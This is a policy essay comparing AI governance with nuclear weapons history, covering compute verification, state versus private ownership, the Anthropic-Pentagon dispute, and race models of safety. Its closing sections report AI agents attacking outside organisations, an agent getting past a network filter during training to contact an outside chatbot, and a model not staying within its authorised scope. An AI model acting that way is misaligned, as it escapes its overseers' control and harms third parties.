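Even if models can't be counted, it might be possible to count the things needed to make them. Many proposals for controlling AI treat computing power, or "compute", as the counterpart of plutonium and enriched uranium. Panda objects that "fissile material is not compute" and thinks the comparison has serious limits.

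He argues that we are lucky here, because only two isotopes of two elements are suitable for the core of a bomb. The IAEA also uses physics to estimate roughly how much of each matters. It calls this amount a significant quantity and sets it at 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. If all of Iran's 450 kilograms is enriched to 60%, it contains about 270 kilograms of that isotope, or nearly eleven significant quantities. A skilled designer can build a bomb with less than the official amount, but a chain reaction always requires some minimum mass.

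Nobody can calculate in the same way how dangerous a model a given number of chips will produce, because that also depends on the model's data, its design and how its developer trains it, all of which keep changing. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above a certain size, and better methods every year halve the computing needed for the same result. After three years, a run one-eighth of the maximum permitted size will be enough to produce a model that the agreement was meant to prevent, and nobody will have broken the agreement.

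AI Frontiers also objects that no input to AI is as easy to withhold as plutonium. When its essay appeared in 2025, one Taiwanese company made most of the advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch supplier. But the essay predicts that this concentration will be temporary, and cites reports of large-scale chip smuggling to China.

The usual reply is that chips and data centres are physical, so someone can find them, count them and check what they are connected to. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, takes nuclear verification as a case study for AI, particularly for development that depends on thousands of specialised chips. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that a frontier training run needs power, cooling and a great deal of equipment, so it leaves evidence before the model is finished. This holds even if the chips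 are smuggled, because they are still physical objects and a hidden frontier run would need thousands of them in places with enough electricity.

The reply seems right that governments could learn who is able to train a large model, which is worth knowing. But it doesn't tell them how much computing power is dangerous, and Daley himself expects computing power to be only a temporary stand-in for capability. Some newer models also become more capable by doing more computation when they answer a question, which requires no new training run that anyone could detect.

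### Verifying a limit

*If you can't trust then verify* recalls that American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russians did the same in Utah. Two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, had an identical first stage, but only the SS-20 was banned. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) explains that inspectors told them apart by the neutrons they gave off. It argues that AI has no equivalent, because examining a model's weights from outside does not reveal how the model will behave.

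The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, goes further and calls it a category error to apply "count-and-cap" methods to a general-purpose technology. It thinks the real contest is over inputs such as computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. That is a fair description of the race, but three of those four inputs can be counted, which weakens it as an objection to monitoring.

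Daley tests the idea on a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. A single data centre may serve ordinary customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces, so an inspector who checks the size of one run may also learn how fast the country can mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks are. If the host restricts access to protect these secrets, the other side becomes less sure that the host is complying and asks for more access. That request makes the host more worried about spying.

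Engineers are working on verification methods that reveal less. Free Times describes software from Lucid Computing that runs in a protected part of a chip and gives only a yes or no answer about what the chip is doing. Another firm, Amodo Design, repeats parts of a computation to check that a data centre is running the model it declared. Neither method can detect training in a data centre that nobody knows about. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) thinks workable approaches exist for some agreements, but expects severe political difficulty with detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

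Better instruments wouldn't settle how much doubt a government should accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a seismologist. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) and James McKeon likewise regard politics as the main obstacle to nuclear verification throughout its history. They also complain that people who apply lessons from nuclear verification to AI often conflate two different tasks. IAEA inspections concern material inside a single country, while arms control treaties let rivals check each other's compliance with agreed limits. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would be of the second kind, for which verification rules have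 ranged from intrusive missile inspections to remote monitoring for nuclear tests.

Detecting violations early matters more for AI than it did for missiles. Inspectors who found a banned missile could insist that its owner destroy it, even if it had been there for years. If inspectors discover a banned training run after the developer has finished the model and copied it, Daley writes, they learn of the violation too late to prevent it.

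## One government custodian and many competing firms

Washington and Moscow could keep their promises to limit missiles by giving orders to their own forces, but if Washington and Beijing agreed to limit AI training runs, they would be making promises about what companies do. Ownership also matters when there is no treaty, because the owner of a dangerous technology decides how cautiously to use it and bears much of the burden of caution.

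### What the government monopolised

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the American bomb programme from the Army to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission owned all the country's plutonium and enriched uranium, and nearly every plant that could make them. The Act made it illegal for anyone else to build an atomic weapon without permission and abolished patents on inventions useful only for such weapons. The armed forces were the only customer for these weapons and could get them only from the commission.

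At first, civilians at the Atomic Energy Commission kept the bombs, and the military services needed an order from the President to get one. Military leaders complained that this would cause delays in a war, but President Truman refused to change it in 1948. He gave the Air Force nine bombs in 1951, during the Korean War, and Eisenhower moved most of the stockpile into military hands over the following decade. The commission gave up the last finished weapons in 1967. Part of the reason for the transfer was that sealed-pit weapons had replaced bombs with removable capsules, so civilians no longer had a separate piece to hold back.

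Civilian custody had been a kind of use control, because an officer who wanted to drop a bomb without authority would first have had to get it from another agency. In late 1960 a congressional group toured NATO bases on allied soil and found American-owned bombs on allied aircraft, ready for allied pilots and in some cases guarded by a single American sentry. President Kennedy ordered PALs for the weapons in Europe in 1962, and these did some of the job that civilian custody had done.

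The US government hired contractors to design and build its bombs. The University of California ran the laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore. A subsidiary of AT&T, the telephone company, ran Sandia from 1949 and took no profit. General Electric operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state, and Dow Chemical made plutonium parts at Rocky Flats in Colorado. The government even created some competition by opening Livermore in 1952, partly as a rival to Los Alamos. But it owned the weapons sites and everything they produced, and the University of California could not sell a warhead, publish its design or veto a target.

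### How one owner could make weapons safer

The best example is the end of airborne alert in 1968, when the Air Force stopped keeping armed bombers in the air. One government could make that decision without losing business to a competitor. Suppose instead that five companies had owned the bombers and earned their income from flying hours. A company that grounded its fleet would have lost business to the other four, which would have kept most of the bombs in the air.

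A single owner could also set standards that nobody could escape by going elsewhere. Los Alamos and Livermore competed to design the next warhead, but both had to meet Walske's 1968 limits. If a design didn't meet them, the laboratory had no other buyer who might care less about safety. Likewise, an engineer who lost his security clearance at one site could not do the same work for a competitor.

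A monopoly also reduces the number of decision-makers who can make a disastrous mistake. Suppose five AI companies each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and each company has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. If their judgements are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one company releases its model. A single owner with equally good judgement would have a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model.

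Having more teams helps, however, when the task is to find a hidden fault. If five teams each have an independent 30% chance of finding it, and whoever finds it tells the others, there is an 83% chance that all five will learn of it, compared with 30% for a single team. A monopolist can also hire several teams, as the United States did to some extent by paying for two weapons laboratories, but it then has to heed what they report.

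### How one owner could make them more dangerous

The same government that ordered the airborne alert flights kept them going for seven years after Goldsboro before stopping them. Secrecy kept designs from the Soviet Union, but it also hid mistakes and risks from people who might have objected. The public could not read Parker Jones's review of the Goldsboro accident until 2013. In December 1949, staff at Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air in a secret experiment, and the people living downwind didn't find out until 1986.

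The government was also judging its own work. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power until Congress split the two roles in 1974. The Department of Energy, which later took over the weapons plants, had to keep up production while supervising how contractors handled waste. In 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, one of the department's plants, and the company then running it pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992. The Rocky Flats case involved pollution rather than an accidental explosion, but it shows how poorly a government can supervise its own plants when it badly wants what they produce.

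Even under one authority, people wanted different things. The Air Force's bomber and missile commanders disliked locks that might stop their crews from firing in a war, and the Navy kept PALs off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the Air Force had set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch, but the Air Force denies it.

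When the Pentagon was slow to act on their warnings, Sandia's engineers had nobody else to turn to, and they risked prison if they went to the press. A worried engineer at an AI company can talk to the press or move to a competitor. One order was enough to take the SRAM-A missile off alert bombers, but that order came 16 years after the first warnings.

So the government's monopoly let it apply safety measures everywhere, but didn't make it want them. Private ownership is still a critical difference for the hopeful argument. Ending airborne alert probably did more than any device to keep the later safety record clean, and competing companies would have found that much harder to do. The difference doesn't weaken the pessimistic argument, because the accidents happened under a monopoly.

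### Release decisions in private hands

According to figures cited in *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. An AI company's executives normally decide what to train, how long to test it and when to release it. They make more money if more people use the model, and they need investors to pay for the next one.

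In War on the Rocks, Gibbons compares these executives to the President, who alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. Both arrangements give one person enormous responsibility, which makes people nervous. She cites polls in which most Americans are uncomfortable with the President's sole authority, and a former colleague of Sam Altman who told another that Altman shouldn't have "his finger on the button". She concedes that an executive isn't launching a weapon that kills millions in half an hour, but he may release a model that other people later use to do great harm.

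Gibbons thinks the comparison breaks down because AI executives face weaker guardrails than the President does. Voters choose the President, Congress can impeach him, his cabinet can invoke the 25th Amendment, and officers can refuse an illegal order to launch. AI executives have no democratic mandate and answer to investors. Their employees can resign in public, but this leaves the executives in charge. She concludes that only oversight and regulation of every company involved will reduce the risk.

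Presidents do have a mandate from voters, but it had little to do with the safety of the weapons. Nobody voted on strong links, and elected presidents left weapons without them for years. The checks on a president are also a poor fit for a launch decision, because impeachment takes weeks and a president under missile attack has only minutes to decide. Outside checks are much better suited to the release of an AI model, because a company can wait a month for a second opinion and lose only money and perhaps its competitive position.

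Daalder goes further than Gibbons and wants governments to both control and own the technology. He argues that the last time humanity built something that could destroy it, the lasting solution was global regulation and government ownership, with the state as custodian. He admits he has no tidy policy to offer, but he suggests that the European Union buy Anthropic, a proposal he calls outlandish. The company could keep developing its models, and an owner committed to regulation would control how people used them.

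Daalder's history needs two corrections. Private companies did build nuclear weapons, and still do, under contract, but the law denied them ownership of the weapons and the right to make decisions about them. The global part of the solution also largely failed at the start, as Daalder explains. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put all atomic energy under international control, but it required the United States to give up its advantage on the promise that everyone else would hold back, and it failed almost immediately.

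The purchase would also fail to reproduce most of the benefits of the nuclear monopoly. If the EU bought Anthropic, it would own one of several frontier developers, and a cautious owner would lose customers to OpenAI and Google just as a cautious company would. Daalder mentions estimates that Anthropic could raise a trillion dollars or more in a public offering, several times the EU's annual budget. The US government can block foreign takeovers on security grounds and would probably block this one.

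### Why general-purpose technology is hard to monopolise

Horowitz and Kahn, in their 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, reject the nuclear model for AI altogether. They describe the non-proliferation system as essentially an export cartel whose members supply nuclear materials to some countries for energy and deny them to others that want bombs. A cartel works only if its members control something nobody can get without them, and Horowitz and Kahn think AI has no such ingredient.

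They also stress how narrow nuclear technology is. Its most important geopolitical use is in weapons, and it supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI has uses in almost every industry, and most of them have nothing to do with weapons. They answer the worry that AI could help amateurs make weapons of mass destruction by pointing out that a larger supply of physics PhDs could too, and that governments don't regulate advanced degrees like weapons. They would rather leave AI to the bodies that already oversee each field, such as the Food and Drug Administration for medicine and the International Civil Aviation Organization for aviation.

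Klyman and Piliero also argue that civilian and military uses are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. A country can run a power reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so the United States can offer reactor fuel to nearly 50 countries on terms that keep them from doing either. An AI model has no separate peaceful mode, and one that helps chemists find new drugs may also help someone make a nerve agent. A government that wanted to monopolise the dangerous uses would therefore have to take over the useful ones too.

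The comparison with PhDs is weak, because a government can't quickly make a million copies of a physicist, and a physicist asked to help with a bomb may call the police. The other arguments are good ones against a monopoly on all AI, which would have one agency own every spam filter and translation app. But a monopoly on frontier models would be much narrower. Klyman and Piliero themselves note that few organisations have the computing power to build the most advanced models. Their count of 51 to two is of who built notable models in 2023, and many of those models were nowhere near dangerous.

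The stronger objection to a frontier monopoly is that it wouldn't last long if open-weight models really are only about four months behind. Horowitz and Kahn call superintelligence an unproven idea, but accept in AI Frontiers that it might be an exception, giving whoever builds it first a lasting advantage. In that case, the frontier would be worth monopolising in roughly the way the bomb was.

A state can also take responsibility for companies without owning them. Klyman and Piliero point to the Outer Space Treaty, under which governments are responsible for what their companies do in space and so have a reason to control them. They suggest a similar rule for AI, and mandatory risk assessments in secure facilities before a company deploys an advanced system commercially.

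### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute that began in 2026 between the US government and an AI developer over how the military could use a model is still in the courts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to use lethal force on its own, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance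 AI would make possible.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" in a meeting with Anthropic, but gave it three days to drop the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with it.

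The Pentagon designated the company under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged both:

| Law | Court | Winner | Status in autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Title 10, section 3252 | Federal district court in California | Anthropic (August 27) | A permanent injunction blocks the designation |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | The Pentagon, 2–1 (September 25) | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

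In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government initially argued that the company could tamper with Claude after the military installed it, but dropped that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The judge saw no sign that the government genuinely feared sabotage, since it had considered declaring the company essential a few days earlier and kept negotiating with it afterwards.

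The appeals court disagreed about whether the Pentagon had to show bad intent, at least under the other law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority didn't require this, while the dissenting judge would have. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

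The majority relied partly on Anthropic's power to shape Claude. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), it was enough for the judges that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory update it. They also cited cases in which Claude had refused agency requests. One was at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing to suggest that the agency was unhappy with Anthropic's fix.

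The courts have deemed only one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic unlawful, although Gibbons writes that they have deemed the Pentagon's action unlawful as a whole. The other designation still allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their defence work, but doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to keep treating that designation as binding.

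On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company says the judges turned a law about hostile foreign suppliers into one that could reach any contractor, and it puts its lost business in the billions of dollars, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government replied on November 18 that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the petition because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases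 since 2018.

### Who decides what a weapon may do

The Pentagon's position looks reasonable by comparison with nuclear weapons, since it would never let Sandia decide which of the President's orders are valid. Thayer (2026) defends the position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He argues that the California judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a vital system keeps control over its lawful military uses.

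But Anthropic had much less control than this suggests. Its two restrictions were contract terms rather than a lock like a PAL. The company had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't directly see what the military did with Claude. The appeals court's worry about training is more serious, because a developer could train a model to refuse certain tasks and nobody could reliably find the refusal by inspecting the weights. But that is true of every developer, and the Pentagon kept buying from the others.

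The builders of a warhead have no say over its targets, but they can object that it is unsafe, and the Nuclear Weapons Council can settle disagreements about that. Part of Anthropic's objection was also about safety, since it warned that its product wasn't reliable enough for a particular job. Its objection to surveillance was mostly about what the government ought to do, and a weapons laboratory would not succeed with that kind of objection. Anthropic and the government had no council to hear the warning, so they negotiated by email until the deadline and then went to court.

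MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials argue that developers will stop setting safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get them blacklisted. That seems likely for companies that depend on defence contracts but less clear for others, because a company can keep strict rules for the public and write looser ones for the military, as Anthropic had already done.

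### If the government took over the laboratories

To nationalise the five main American developers and put their frontier models under one agency, the US government would probably need an act of Congress, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority. The government could own the weights while the companies kept running the data centres under contract, much as the University of California ran Los Alamos, so the engineers wouldn't have to become civil servants.

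The agency would restore some of the nuclear arrangement at once. It could hold back a model for a year without losing customers to another American company, so it would face less commercial pressure to weaken a safety pledge. It could impose the same rules on every test environment and the same screening on everyone with access to the weights. Daalder notes that Anthropic discovered its models' attacks on outside companies only because it checked its logs after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. A single owner could have ordered every laboratory to check on the same day. It could also have classified the whole affair, so that outsiders would not have known to ask about it.

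Government ownership would not solve the problems that come from the technology itself. A government model would be as hard to understand as a private one, its agents would still search for ways around barriers, and a thief could still copy it while leaving the original in place. The agency could not recall open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

A government custodian would also have to decide whether to keep selling access to the models. The government never faced this choice with nuclear weapons, because the public didn't use them. If it kept serving hundreds of millions of customers, it would have many of the same reasons as a business to release the next model quickly. If it stopped, the models could sit idle like warheads, but people would turn to open models and foreign services.

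Foreign developers would remain too. Suppose the five American companies and two Chinese ones, DeepSeek and Alibaba, each have a dangerous model and an independent 10% chance of wrongly releasing it. The chance that at least one does so is 52%. Merging the American five into one agency would reduce this to 27%, a real improvement, assuming the agency judged as well as the companies do. The merger would not change the race with China. The nuclear comparison holds here, since the US government's monopoly at home never gave it any control over Soviet weapons.

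The dispute with Anthropic gives some idea of how the government might behave as an owner. The government wanted fewer restrictions than Anthropic did and tried to punish the company for refusing. This is only one dispute under one administration, and in June the same government imposed an export control stricter than anything Anthropic wanted. But if an agency both owned the models and wanted to use them in war, there would be no separate developer to refuse its demands.

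Congress could deal with this by bringing back the civilian custody of 1946, so that one agency held the weights and the military had to ask for access. This would be easier than it was with bombs, because the military can use a model that runs on someone else's servers, while the Air Force couldn't use a bomb that was in the commission's vault. But commanders would want copies on their own networks in case a war cut the connection, and the services won custody of the bombs with much the same argument.

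## How competition affects safety in each case

The armed services wanted custody of the bombs because they feared a surprise attack, and they took many of their risks with the weapons for the same reason. The Air Force kept armed bombers in the air so that Soviet missiles couldn't destroy them on the ground. President Eisenhower secretly authorised commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper on technology races (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), notes that he knew this could lead to "something foolish down the chain of command".

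Leaving safety devices out of a warhead gained the military much less. It saved weight and money, but rarely enough to change who was ahead. The insensitive explosive that the Navy left out of Trident II would have reduced the missile's performance somewhat, but it's hard to see what the Soviet Union could have gained from that. Both sides already had more weapons than they needed to destroy each other. According to calculations from the 1960s published in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), by former Pentagon officials Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, 400 one-megaton warheads reaching the Soviet Union would destroy about 76% of its industry, and 800 would destroy 77%.

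An AI developer that works on safety gives up mostly time, and a delay of a few months can lose it the lead. The effect of the delay may also grow over time. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and its better models speed up its research so much that the lead grows by 5% a month. A year later, it is almost eleven months ahead. If it first gives up three months of its lead to work on safety, it is only about five and a half months ahead a year later, so the delay has reduced its lead by more than five months.

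The 5% is invented, and nobody knows the real figure. Kluth writes in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* that the industry has already entered a phase of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI agents build the next generation of models. If leads were already compounding quickly, the frontier companies should be pulling away from everyone else, but Epoch estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind them.

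Even without compounding, this difference is critical for the hopeful argument. The United States could make its warheads safer without falling behind, although it often took far too long to do so, but an AI company may not have that option. The difference also weakens the evidence for the pessimistic argument, though not necessarily its conclusion. The nuclear accidents show that fear of a first strike leads militaries to keep weapons dangerously ready for use, but AI companies don't keep their models on alert. Pessimists therefore need other evidence that a race to be first makes people careless.

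### A model of the race

Some of that evidence is theoretical. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a simple race between teams trying to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability, *c*, which it can't change.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions count against a team.
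4. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.2, team B has 0.9, both know this, and the enmity is 0.6. If both teams choose complete safety, A wins and gets 1, while B gets 0.4. But B can do better by lowering its safety to just under 0.7, which puts its score just above A's. B would then win with nearly a 70% chance of success, which is worth almost 0.7 to it. A can see this coming and lowers its own safety to stay ahead, and B then has to go lower still.

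A and B stop cutting safety when A's safety reaches 0.5. B could still win, but only by lowering its own safety below 0.2, which would make winning worth less than 0.2 to it. Letting A win is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to B, so B has nothing to gain by cutting further. A wins the race and has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

When teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety level equals the capability gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Here that is 0.3 divided by 0.6, or 0.5. If the gap were only 0.06, the safety level would be 0.1 and the chance of disaster 90%. If the gap stayed at 0.3 but the enmity fell to 0.3, A could be completely safe and still win.

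In this race, A gets 0.5 and B gets 0.2, half of what each would have had if both had chosen complete safety. Both would therefore benefit from an agreement to be safe, but B would also benefit from breaking it, so A would need some way to check that B was keeping it.

The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know and how many of them there are. The following figures come from the paper's formulas, for an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2:

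| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The increase from two teams to five is bad news for a technology that competing companies own, since the nuclear race had two main competitors. (In the middle row, extra teams can reduce the risk if capability matters enough. Only weak teams gamble there, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.)

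Knowing how far along rivals are makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. It has less reason to do so if it doesn't know its rival's position, because it might be adding risk to a race it would have won anyway. This is a problem for proposals to have inspectors check training runs, since the inspections might also reveal how close the race is.

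Later work makes this less worrying. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) find that rivals who learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drastically reduce safety. On balance, races in their model are less dangerous when everyone's capability is public than when each side knows only its own, except when a small lead almost decides the winner. They also find that races in which small leads matter a great deal are usually the most dangerous, and the AI race is one of these if AI leads compound.

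### Where the model fits

The Cold War had no finishing line like the one in the model. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the race went on for another four decades. The Manhattan Project fits the model better, because its scientists feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His calculations were flawed, but Stafford and colleagues report that some worry remained until the first test, in July 1945. Even this case doesn't fit perfectly, because the Americans went ahead with the test although Germany had surrendered two months earlier.

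The AI race has a finishing line only if the first company or country to reach some level of ability can keep everyone else from catching up. Otherwise, a company that takes an extra three months over one model can try again with the next.

The assumption that safety puts a team at a disadvantage fits AI better than it fits warheads, but it fits AI only in part. Customers don't want an agent that deletes their files or fakes its results, so work that prevents this may help a company win. But they will hardly notice if a company skips work on preventing rare disasters. Competition might therefore make AI more reliable in ordinary use without reducing the worst risks.

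In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, which is too optimistic for both technologies. The United States and the Soviet Union both had dangerous arsenals for decades, whoever was ahead. Likewise, an AI agent doesn't have to be the best in the world to break into another company's computers.

### When safety research raises the risk

Stafford and colleagues built a model in which safety research can backfire. Two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. At each turn, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait.

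In one example, the weaker version of a technology has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. If the most powerful version carries a risk of more than about 20%, both states can hold back. The leader and the laggard both wait, and if the laggard catches up, they both deploy the weaker version. But if the risk of the powerful version is below about 17%, both states deploy it at every stage. If researchers cut that risk from 21% to 16%, they make the technology safer, but states that previously ran a risk of 5% or less on each attempt now run a risk of 16%.

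Better locks on nuclear weapons may have slightly encouraged riskier deployment. When a congressional group found American bombs on allied aircraft in 1960, the simplest remedy would have been to remove the bombs. Coded locks called permissive action links (PALs) made it easier to leave them there. An AI company that trains its model to refuse dangerous requests can sell it to the public, which it might not have risked otherwise. Millions of people can then look for ways around the refusals.

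In a model with illustrative numbers, a safety improvement can raise overall risk because states respond by deploying more, but nobody has measured this effect for AI. This isn't a general argument against safety research, because a large enough improvement reduces overall risk even if states deploy more. Bitter rivals may also be deploying the most powerful version already, and if they are, any improvement helps.

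In the model, catching up can also, unexpectedly, make a laggard more cautious. If enmity is high and the laggard is reasonably capable, it may deploy something it doesn't understand because it has little other chance of winning. If it caught up, it could reach the same level of performance more safely. A laggard that is hopelessly behind tends to give up. Hatz summarises the paper as a warning about closely matched competitors, but this leaves out the finding that catching up can make a laggard more cautious.

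American export controls are meant to keep China behind. In this model, they reduce the risk if they leave China too far behind to compete, but may increase it if they leave China just far enough behind to gamble. The paper doesn't settle which applies, and it warns against using the model to decide whether to widen or narrow a gap. It suggests that reducing enmity may work better, and in the model this never makes things worse.

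### Nobody gains from an accident

One might reply that even hostile rivals share an interest in avoiding accidents. Neither superpower wanted its bombs to go off by mistake, and each could install better safety switches without the other's agreement. If AI developers expect to suffer from their own accidents, each has a reason to be careful whatever the others do.

In the race model, a disaster is the worst outcome for both teams, yet they end up with a 50% chance of one. If B withdrew for good and A believed it, A could choose complete safety and B would get 0.4 instead of 0.2. But once A has slowed down, B has a good reason to start again.

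Kluth describes much the same problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from cooperation but neither can trust the other. He points out that players who meet repeatedly can reach stability, as he thinks the superpowers did through deterrence. He would like the United States and China to play a stag hunt instead. In that game, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, and one who defects gets only a rabbit, so each prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. In the race model, reducing enmity below 0.3 would have that effect, because B would then rather let A win safely than cut corners to beat it.

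A common interest helps less if people disagree about the size of the risk. Suppose five companies all want to avoid a disaster, and none would knowingly release a model with more than a 5% chance of causing one. They have similar models, each with a 10% chance of causing a disaster, but they estimate the risk at 2%, 6%, 10%, 14% and 18%. Their average estimate is right and four of them hold back, but the most optimistic one releases its model.

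People disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, President Trump called the technology "almost completely good" in November 2026, but added that it has "some bad elements". A few days later Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. With nuclear warheads, officials and engineers all knew what an accidental explosion would do and disagreed mostly about how likely one was.

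The common interest is also weaker if other people bear most of the harm. Suppose being first would benefit a country by 10 units, and an AI disaster would harm it by 40 and the rest of the world by 160. If the country considers only its own interests, it will accept a risk of up to 25%. For the world as a whole, any risk above 5% is too high. A company might accept more than 25%, because it can't lose more than it owns.

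An accidental nuclear explosion at Goldsboro would mainly have killed Americans, so the American government had a strong reason to prevent it. Some accidents did harm other countries, such as the bomber crashes that contaminated parts of Spain and Greenland, and an explosion that started a war could have killed people in many countries. But on the whole, the owner of a warhead had more to lose from an accident than anyone else did. This isn't obviously true of AI, because an agent can attack computers anywhere and a rival can steal a model and misuse it.

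Bearing the harm from an accident isn't enough to make a competitor careful. In another version of Stafford and colleagues' model, where an accident hurts only the state that causes it, rivals could still take more risks than they would without competition, because losing the race also hurts them. Warheads had the further advantage that skimping on a safety switch didn't help a state get ahead of its rivals.

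### Pauses and pledges in 2026

The past year gives some idea of how real companies behave under this pressure. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles the race model, in which the leading team can take only as many precautions as its lead allows.

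But in the summer, after their agents had attacked outside organisations, both Anthropic and OpenAI did stop some of their work:

| Announced | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 18 | OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| August 18 | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of this kind | Until August 28 |
| August 31 | Anthropic | Its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
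| By September 25 | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it is confident in new safeguards |

OpenAI gives the August details in *Path to Astra*. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes its own pause and a halt to outside tests of hacking ability. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* traces OpenAI's September pause to an agent that got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot.

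These pauses contradict the most extreme pessimistic argument, that no competitor will ever stop. They are weaker evidence for the hopeful argument, because the companies stopped only after something had gone wrong, and the August pauses lasted only weeks. A better example of caution is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A fault like that would have hurt OpenAI's customers, and therefore OpenAI, so the company had a commercial as well as a moral reason to hold the model back.

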